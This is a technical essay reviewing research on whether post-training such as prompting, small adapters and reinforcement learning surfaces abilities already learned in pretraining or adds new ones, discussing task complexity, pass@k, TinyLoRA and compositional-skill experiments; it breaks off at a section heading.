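*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes to limit the amount of help, wherever in the model it acts. A task *T* consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The complexity of the task at a score *d* is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches that score on average:

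*C*(*T_d*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *d* }.

The program has to contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of word problems it would need some way to read English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. With a language model available, it could be much shorter. The researchers write *C*(*T_d* | θ) for the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can use the model's weights, θ, at no cost. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

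*I*(*T_d*; θ) = *C*(*T_d*) − *C*(*T_d* | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program gets a high score from a pretrained model. Nobody can measure *I*, since that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems without a model. The researchers therefore estimate only *C*(*T_d* | θ) and assume that their tasks would be complex without a model.

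Under this definition, having an ability is a matter of degree and depends on the score required. A model might need a program of only a few hundred bytes to solve 70% of a set of problems, but one of many megabytes to solve 90%. Raghavendra and colleagues had argued that steady improvement with more examples counts against the hypothesis, but under this definition it doesn't have to, because a higher score may need a longer program.

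The definition also ignores running time. A program that has the model answer each question 1,000 times and returns the most common answer would count as short, even though it would be slow.

### Prompts, examples and adapters as programs

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, but the length of any program that reaches a given score is an upper bound on the complexity at that score. The researchers wrote their programs in Python, did not count the code in standard libraries, and tried three ways of adapting a model.

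The simplest programs contain a prompt, such as URIAL's. The program stores the prompt in compressed form and uses the model to decompress it. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model already expects therefore adds little to the program's length.

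A program can also contain training examples, like the thousand in LIMA. It decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, uses the updated model to decompress the next batch, and so on. It doesn't have to contain the tuned weights, because anyone with the base model can repeat the training.

Other programs contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*. Training sets only the numbers in *A* and *B*. Each number takes up 16 bits, or fewer in a variant that also learns how precisely to store them.

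Parameter counts can overstate how much tuning adds. Even at one bit per parameter, an update to every weight of the smallest model in the study would be 3 billion bits. The whole mathematics training set is only about 30 million bits, and the update can't contain more information about mathematics than the data it came from.

### What short programs achieved

The researchers tested SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They used checkpoints from the end of the main pretraining stage, before mid-training. Without a special program, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the larger Olmo 3 model to 72.2%.

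Much of that length isn't specific to mathematics. The program's length suggests that it used a prompt, and the script for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If so, the prompt itself added only about 650 bits. This is far too little to hold a method for solving word problems and the English needed to read them, so the weights must already have held nearly everything needed to score 72.2%. The prompt could still have supplied a useful habit, such as writing out each step.

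Other tasks gave similar results. On translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Instruction following required larger programs. IFEval tests this ability with requests whose rules software can check, such as using only lower-case letters. The models reached their best IFEval scores with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

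Raising the largest model's GSM8K score by another six points, to 78.4%, took a program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times the length of the first. Even the longest programs did not do substantially better. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small training sets at intermediate lengths, and adapters when length was barely limited.

To see what pretraining contributed, the researchers applied the same methods to networks with random weights.

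| Best score, Olmo 3 7B | Random weights | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.1% | 67.6% |
| IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% |

Training on all 395,000 examples in the training set for GSM8K barely helped a network with random weights, so those examples can't explain the 67.6% without pretraining. The random network's 26.6% on IFEval is probably less impressive than it looks, since even nonsense can obey a rule such as avoiding commas.

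### Does post-training only shorten the program?

Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed programs of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. The researchers see this as a precise version of the idea that post-training surfaces what pretraining taught, since post-training greatly reduces the information needed to reach a strong score.

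However, the program would also become shorter if post-training taught the model an entirely new skill. Post-training moves information into the weights, and the definition doesn't count information stored there. The short length of the programs before post-training is better evidence for surfacing. Five million bits is about 600 kilobytes, while the model's pretraining data took up more than 20 terabytes.

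Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Does this rise also count as surfacing abilities the base model already had?

The researchers found programs that reached scores of up to 58.4% from the pretrained weights, so the ability to score that high can be said to be in the base model already. They found none that scored higher, even when they retrained every weight on the mathematics data. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the base model could already do what a score of 82.8% requires. It doesn't rule this out, because better training data or a better prompt might have reached a higher score.

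Some of SmolLM3's 24-point gain on GSM8K could easily come from mid-training rather than post-training. The "pretrained" checkpoint seems to come before mid-training, in which the model trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens after its first 8 trillion. Post-training used much less data, at 37.5 billion tokens.

Both models' post-training also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and the researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain why short programs were enough after post-training. They therefore repeated the comparison on two control tasks, translation and e-SNLI, which requires a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. But they present these results only as curves, without giving numbers or discussing the results in the text, so their case still rests mainly on two tasks that the models had been trained on.

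All the program lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably far too high. SmolLM3 reached its best pretrained score on GSM8K only with a program of 50 billion bits, about the space needed to store all its weights. A program that stored the 30 million bits of training data and repeated the same training should produce the same weights, and it would be less than a thousandth as long. The reduction from gigabytes to kilobytes was therefore probably smaller than it looks.

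The hypothesis also requires some idea of what counts as short, but the researchers set no threshold because they see no principled way to choose one. A megabyte is tiny compared with the pretraining data, but it can hold a long novel. Whether the result on IFEval supports the hypothesis depends on which comparison seems more relevant.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Some of the smallest updates come from reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed an adapter called TinyLoRA to find out how few numbers training has to set. It starts from a standard decomposition of each weight matrix, *W* ≈ *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which picks out the matrix's main directions. It then combines them using fixed random matrices *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on:

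*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …)*V*ᵀ.

Training sets only the numbers *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and all the layers can share them. So it can adjust as few as one parameter and still change every adapted matrix.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters (26 bytes). The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the model's original score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain was either about 15 points or less than four.

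On harder tests, the effect is larger than the smaller of those two figures. Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, the model averaged 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 53.2% with 196. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2%, so training just 13 produced about two-thirds of the full improvement. The untrained and fully trained scores come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gap between them and the other two scores.

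Instruction tuning gained much less from such a small update. With 13 trained parameters, it reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training has to fit every token of an example, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit depends only on whether the answer is right.

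What does a result like this prove?

Twenty-six bytes can't contain the rules of arithmetic, let alone the English needed to understand a word problem, so nearly everything must have come from the weights the model already had. This is strong evidence that this reinforcement learning run added little information. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

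But the model had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what the base model could do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* is more relevant because it measures improvement over models that had only been pretrained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

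The result also depends on the model. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, whereas a single one raised Qwen's accuracy by around five points. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they mention that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems. If it did, 13 parameters might be enough to bring out familiar solutions but not to improve reasoning more generally.

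Researchers sometimes report the share of parameters that training changes, which is weaker evidence than a count of bytes. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an adapter with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model matched the accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that the base model already had the necessary reasoning patterns. But 0.27% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 19 million parameters, which can hold a lot of new information. The small training set, only 100 problems, is stronger evidence, although it conveyed more information than 100 correct answers would, because the adapter learned to match the reinforcement-learned model's probabilities for whole solutions.

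### Can a small update add a new ability?

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also use very small updates, but they describe the result as new capabilities. They first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The TinyLoRA adapter kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy.

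They argue that a short update has no room to memorise the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems, so if the updated model does well on those problems, the update must contain something that also works on new ones. From this they derive a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the length of the update in bits and shrinks as the number of training problems increases. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

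This is good evidence that the improvement isn't memorisation, but no evidence that the ability was new, because an ability from pretraining would also work on new problems once training had made it reliable. Some of the improvement may also be in how the model formats its answers. The general-knowledge test, for instance, accepted an answer only if the model put it in a special box.

Still, a small update or a small tuning set could teach a narrow skill, such as a simple procedure for checking arithmetic. The length of the update limits how much information it can add, but a little information can make a large difference.

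The length of an update doesn't show how hard it was to find, either. Zhu and colleagues got better results by training a large adapter first than by training the tiny one directly with reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* likewise counts only the finished program, not the search that produced it. A short update may exist for an ability that nobody could have brought out without extensive training.

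### Measuring what a model learns from its data

Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length, takes the training run into account. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer, using the same compression as above. They add up these numbers and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

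EDL = Σ loss before training on example *i* − *n* × final test loss,

where *n* is the number of training examples. The result measures how much the model learned from the data that also helps it with new examples. If the answers in the training set are random, the expected result is zero, however well the model memorises them.

Suppose that two models each need 5 bits per answer at first and 1 bit after training. One improves all at once after 10 examples, which gives an excess description length of 40 bits. The other improves all at once after 1,000 examples, which gives 4,000 bits. The finished models are equally good, but the second absorbed far more information from its training data, which suggests that it had more to learn.

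Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to explain why bringing out an existing ability should look different from teaching a new one. When a model already has an ability, an example may only have to show that this is the ability to use. Reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one example can settle which kind the user wants. A new skill may have many separate parts, and the training data has to cover all of them. If there were 50 equally common parts and each random example showed one, it would take about 225 examples on average to see every part. Until then, additional examples can become more valuable, because the model can't do the whole task without the missing parts.

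*Bits That Count* reports this difference in real models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked this pattern to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. That evidence matters because it would be circular to call an ability old just because the model learned it quickly.

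The measure depends on the training method, so two developers can get different figures from the same model and data. Learning a format can also be counted as learning a skill. For example, a model that has to write "The answer is" before each answer will improve quickly at first just by learning the phrase, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

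## Does reinforcement learning only make existing answers more likely?

Some reinforcement learning runs improve a model with an update of only a few bytes, which suggests that they mostly change how often the model gives answers it could already give. For RLHF, there is also a mathematical argument for this. RLHF rewards good responses and penalises drift from the starting model, and a short calculation shows which model would best balance the two.

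### The best balance between reward and drift

Take a single prompt. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives the response *y*, *q*(*y*) the probability after training, and *R*(*y*) the reward. In the standard form, which Li and Liu also use, training tries to maximise

Σ *q*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.

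Now imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Its worth is the derivative of the objective with respect to *q*(*y*):

*R*(*y*) − β log(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)) − β.

Setting this equal to the same constant for all responses and solving for *q*(*y*) gives

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

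where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1, a bad one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal model then multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a good answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the starting model gave good answers 1% of the time, the optimal model gives them more than 99.5% of the time. If it gave them about one time in 22,000, they rise to 50%. But if it gave them one time in a billion, they rise only to about 0.002%, or one answer in 45,000.

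The optimal model only reweights answers that the starting model could already give, which looks like a proof of the surfacing reading, but the amount of reweighting depends heavily on β. Halving β to 0.05 raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer from 0.002% to about 33%. Some reinforcement learning runs on mathematics use a β of 0.001, which makes the boost exp(1000), enough for practically any correct answer to dominate, however rare it was. If a model trained with such a weak penalty still keeps to answers that the base model often gives, the penalty can't be the reason.

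### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula assumes that training can find the good answers, but the algorithm learns only from the model's own attempts. GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each problem and gives each response a score

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where *r* is the response's own reward. Training makes responses with a positive score more probable and the others less so. A group in which every response fails teaches the model nothing. With eight attempts per problem, a correct answer that the model gives 1% of the time turns up in about 8% of groups. One that it gives one time in a billion turns up in one group out of 125 million, so the run will almost certainly end before it appears.

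The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some prompts can change its answers to others. Practice on easy problems might teach it to check its arithmetic, which could make a correct answer to a hard problem much more probable even if that answer never came up during training. If reinforcement learning does add abilities, it probably does so through this kind of transfer between problems.

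In RLHF, the reward model also makes mistakes, and the exponential magnifies them. With a β of 0.1, overrating a bad answer by half a point multiplies its relative probability by about 150. RLVR mostly avoids this problem, but it often has no drift penalty. Without one, every model that always answers correctly scores the same under the training objective, whether it produces many different solutions or repeats a single one.

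### How pass@k works

The mathematics therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and researchers have turned to measuring which problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Nobody knows *p* exactly, and a single batch of *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of answers, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

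pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no correct one. If two of ten answers are correct and *k* is 5, for example, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is about 78%. Researchers then average over all the problems in a test.

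A model can have a much lower pass@1 than another and still have a higher pass@256. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while a tuned version has a 90% chance on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the tuned model 72%. With ten, they score 18% and 80%. The tuned model's score then stays at 80%, while the base model's reaches 80% at about 80 attempts and 99% at 256. The tuned model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer, but it can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

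### Base models that caught up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University, reported this kind of crossing in real models in 2025. In mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained with RLVR but no instruction tuning. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and general Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME24, which has 30 problems from a 2024 American competition. They also tested programming and problems with images, but the starting models for those tests had already been through instruction tuning or distillation.

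The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME24, one tuned model began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model and still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, only the prompt that the tuned models had trained with. This prompting put the base models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they caught up.

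The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, without a drift penalty. The table shows how one GRPO run progressed. The "new" problems also come from Omni-MATH, while MATH500 is a separate test.

| Problems solved (%) | Training, 1 attempt | Training, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
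| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reliability improved a great deal but the range of solvable problems didn't grow, which is strong evidence that RLVR, at least in this kind of run, surfaces what pretraining taught. The evidence that RLVR shrinks the range is weaker. After 150 steps, the model had made nearly all of its progress on new problems and had lost less than one point at 256 attempts. On MATH500 it was slightly ahead of the base model, as were the five other algorithms tested. Most of the loss came later, when accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones. The model was probably overfitting to its 2,000 training problems by then, and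 a larger training set might have prevented some of the narrowing.

In two comparisons, almost all the problems the tuned model solved were ones the starting model had also solved. On AIME24, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the tuned one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

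Less variety in the tuned model's answers partly explains why it does worse than the base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, until its answers were as varied as the base model's. It did slightly better with many attempts but still fell short of the base model. Adding a drift penalty with a β of 0.001 made pass@128 much worse and left pass@1 about the same, though such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety. Sampling 32 responses per problem in training instead of eight helped a little.

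To check that testing at large *k* can reveal a new ability, the team also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It scored well above the base model at every *k*, so the test can detect an expansion. Unlike the models in these RLVR runs, the distilled model learned from a stronger model's solutions.

Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the tuned models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. They collected 16 tuned-model answers to each of two AIME24 problems and found that the base model's perplexity on them was as low as on its own most typical answers. Two problems is a very small sample, and the average can also hide the tokens that matter. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability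 of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only 1.4%. *Sparse but Critical* found that the effect of RLVR can depend on a similarly small share of tokens.

### Lucky guesses

One objection to using a large *k* is that a model may hit the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of them right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model that tries many different approaches may also benefit more from luck than a tuned model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

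Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers through valid reasoning. On GSM8K, they checked problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 of these and produced at least one valid solution to 24. The tuned model also had 25 and produced valid solutions to 23. For AIME24, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes get right without writing out any reasoning, which left 18. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had valid solutions to five of the six hardest problems it solved. The tuned model had valid solutions to four of six. Programming is the better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident, and the curves there looked much the same.

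A solution can use a valid method and still reach the right answer by luck, though. To illustrate the base model's ability, the team printed a correct answer picked from 2,048 attempts at a hard AIME24 problem about how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. The method is right, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 73. This shows that the base model can set up the problem, but a model that relies on cancelling mistakes can't solve it in quite the same sense as one that gets the arithmetic right.

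Yuan and colleagues make a different objection in a blog post on *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They argue that base models catch up only on tasks where they already do well with enough attempts. On such tasks a tuned model has little left to add. This is a fair point about MATH500, where the base model reached 96%. It works less well for Omni-MATH, where 31% of the new problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts and none of the six training algorithms reduced that share by more than a fraction of a point. Nor does it explain the programming sample, where the starting model left 28 problems unsolved and the RLVR-trained model solved only one of them.

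### Reinforcement learning on half-trained models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when reinforcement learning begins much earlier, while the base model is still poor at the task. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then tuned these checkpoints on about 80,000 grade-school problems in three ways: reinforcement learning alone, instruction tuning alone, and instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

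After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised GSM8K accuracy on a single attempt from about 2% to about 18%. The share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts (pass@8 and pass@32) also rose substantially. When instruction tuning came first, pass@32 rose during that stage and then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do, and that the sharpening in earlier studies arises only when instruction tuning comes first. They hypothesize that instruction tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same problems, leaving little for reinforcement learning to discover.

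Yue and colleagues' mathematics results are hard to reconcile with this. Their tuned models had not been through instruction tuning either, yet the base models still caught up when given enough attempts. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining included so many solved problems that it had much the same effect as instruction tuning. Another is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while in the earlier study base models often needed more than that to overtake their tuned versions. A checkpoint that solves 2% of problems on one attempt might still overtake its tuned version at 500 attempts.

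Whether reinforcement learning appears to expand a model's range or only sharpen it also depends on where the comparison starts. From 10 billion tokens on, models with reinforcement learning alone and models with both kinds of tuning reached about the same pass@32, so both routes expanded the range by a similar amount relative to the base checkpoint. Reinforcement learning produced this expansion when used alone, but instruction tuning had already produced it in the models that received both.

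These results have other limitations. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed, apparently because of the random seed alone, and the researchers report the runs that worked. In one failed run, the training reward looked nearly the same as in a successful one, but GSM8K accuracy barely improved and pass@32 got worse. The researchers tested base checkpoints with eight worked examples in the prompt and tuned models with none. Eight examples was the best setting they found for the base checkpoints, but the difference in prompts makes the comparison inexact. On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone helped much less and still did worse than instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although extra mathematics in the pretraining data narrowed the gap.

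Imitation could also expand the range further. Instruction tuning alone beat reinforcement learning at 8 and 32 attempts when Bansal and colleagues used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one. Good solutions to so many problems are expensive, which is a practical reason to prefer reinforcement learning. But like the distillation result above, this result suggests that many varied solutions from outside can give a model approaches that its own attempts would have taken a long time to find.

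Even with these cautions, the early checkpoints count against the strict view that reinforcement learning only surfaces what pretraining taught. A model that had seen 4 billion tokens solved hardly any word problems, but training on its own attempts with a right-or-wrong signal made it several times more accurate. It needed a few correct answers to start from.

### Learning to combine f and g

Tests on ordinary mathematics are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing a task in which a model predicts what a function does to a string of characters. For instance, if *f* reversed a string and *g* repeated its last letter, *f* would turn "abc" into "cba", and *g* would turn that into "cbaa". They first taught the model the individual functions by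 next-token training. They then used reinforcement learning on combinations of functions and held back some combinations for testing.

The trained model could predict the outputs of function combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions, which were absent from its reinforcement learning. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual steps. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. In their blog post, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone made the model excellent at those but no better at combining them, so the reward has to depend on a combination.

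If the model had only memorised particular pairs of functions, it should have failed on unseen pairs and longer chains. Because it didn't, it must have learned something about how to combine functions in general, such as working out the inner function first and carrying the result forward. This is the strongest evidence so far for the view that reinforcement learning adds new abilities.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The tuned model solved new problems that the pretrained one rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct answers, helped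 early on, but the gains soon levelled off. Both methods learn from the model's own successes, so the gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning did more than copy the successes it started with.

Other experiments have found less improvement on problems that combine skills. *OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematical problem solving, trained models with reinforcement learning on pairs of separate skills and left out any problem that needed both. It reports that accuracy on the separate skills often passed 69%, but that the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills. Neither result contradicts Yuan and colleagues,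 who found the same limitation when they trained on single functions.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is in tension with them. Each of its problems is a chain of parts, and in each part the model has to evaluate or invert a function. The model first had instruction tuning on the individual parts, then reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. If the instruction tuning had also included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill of combining parts to the longer chains. Without any two-part chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model knew every part. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens and generalises the skill of combining but doesn't create it from nothing.

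The difference may simply be how often the model succeeded at first. A model has a decent chance of getting a chain of two functions right by accident, but very little chance with a chain of five. Earlier training can also leave a model less able to go beyond its examples. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models either imitated solutions to combined tasks or learned only the separate skills, then went through reinforcement learning on combined tasks. Those that had imitated solutions scored 78% on two-step problems and 47% on five-step ones. Those that had learned only the separate skills scored 75% and 67%.

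A model may score higher on longer problems because it has learned to combine skills, or just because it has learned to keep going for longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tries to separate these explanations using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree. To make 26 from 2, 3, 4 and 5, a player can work out 2 × 3 and 4 × 5 separately and then add them, which gives a shallow, balanced tree. If each step needs the previous result, the tree is deep and lopsided. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers, as well as tree shapes they had not seen in training, which suggests that they reused parts of earlier solutions. They mastered balanced trees first and stayed unreliable on trees that were deep on the right-hand side. The shape should not have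 made so much difference if the models had only learned to write longer solutions.

Recombining existing skills also seems to have limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that simulate moving objects, with separate problem sets for effects such as gravity, a moving box and multiple objects. Few programs passed all their tests until around step 200, when the success rate jumped. The tuned model could combine effects it had practised separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as a perfectly periodic path. *OMEGA* likewise reports near-zero accuracy after reinforcement learning on most problems that require a new strategy.

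### Is a new combination a new ability?

All of these results are consistent with the view that reinforcement learning surfaces what pretraining taught. The model could already compute *f* and *g*, and its pretraining text presumably included many examples of people doing one thing and then another. On this view, reinforcement learning added only the habit of applying one function after the other. A short instruction such as "work out the inner function first and write down the result" might have had the same effect. If so, the ability would count as already present under the definition based on task complexity.

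But if a skill counts as new only when its parts are new, very few skills are new. A child who can add and knows the multiplication table up to nine times nine has all the parts of long multiplication, but most people would still say the child learns something when a teacher shows how to put them together. Yuan and colleagues make the same comparison with human learning. If new skills required new parts, pretraining itself would add few abilities beyond the first ones, since most of what a model learns late in pretraining builds on what it learned early.

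The parts alone are also a poor guide because errors compound over a long problem. A model that gets each of 30 steps right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises its success rate to 99% per step, it will solve the 30-step problem 74% of the time. The model now usually gives a complete solution that nobody would have seen before this training, even though each step has only become more reliable, which sounds like surfacing.

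The second description is more useful for judging what a model can do, because a developer who tested the base model, even with thousands of attempts, would have found no sign that it could solve the problem. The individual steps matter more for explaining where the ability came from, because the same reinforcement learning would have failed on a model that couldn't do them. Much of the disagreement between Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues comes from treating these two questions as one.

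### Making the answer depend on the base model

Two papers from 2026 therefore ask, more narrowly, what reinforcement learning can do from a given starting point. In one, Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They say post-training surfaces an ability if it makes something in this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

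Li and Liu picture the possible responses as a landscape. Behaviours that the model produces readily lie in basins, and both imitation and reward can make these more stable. Behaviours in the tails are rare on a single attempt but turn up in a large enough sample. Reward can quickly make them common, which is easy to mistake for a new ability. Other behaviours lie behind barriers, because the model would have to take a series of unlikely steps to reach them. Li and Liu argue that reward alone won't get the model past these barriers. Training has to change how the model generates its attempts, for example with a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information. The model can't reach some other behaviours at all without new data or a different model.

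The paper is an argument without experiments, and Li and Liu say that accessible support has no single agreed measure. Their most practical suggestion is to compare reinforcement learning with instruction tuning on answers that a checker has selected. Researchers often use ordinary examples instead, which mixes up the effect of the training method with the quality of the answers it learns from. Abdulsalam and colleagues made nearly this comparison when they tested rejection fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did better. Their reward also depended only on the final answer, so reward without search or outside information may get a model past more barriers than Li and Liu expect, perhaps because easier problems provide a way around them.

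Qu proposes two measurements that researchers can take before training. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution, which pass@*k* at the largest affordable *k* can estimate. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out each necessary step when told exactly what to do. For a solution with steps 1 to *m*, Qu takes the success rate of the weakest step,

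coverage = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₘ),

because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

When both numbers are high, training should mostly make the model more reliable. When only coverage is high, training has to teach the model to combine the steps. When both are low, the model probably needs more data before reinforcement learning can help. If a model seems to solve problems without being able to do the steps, the measurements may be wrong or the model may be using a different method.

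For real problems, Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish. If those few steps help a lot, the model's trouble is in putting the steps together.

### Testing the idea on five-digit strings

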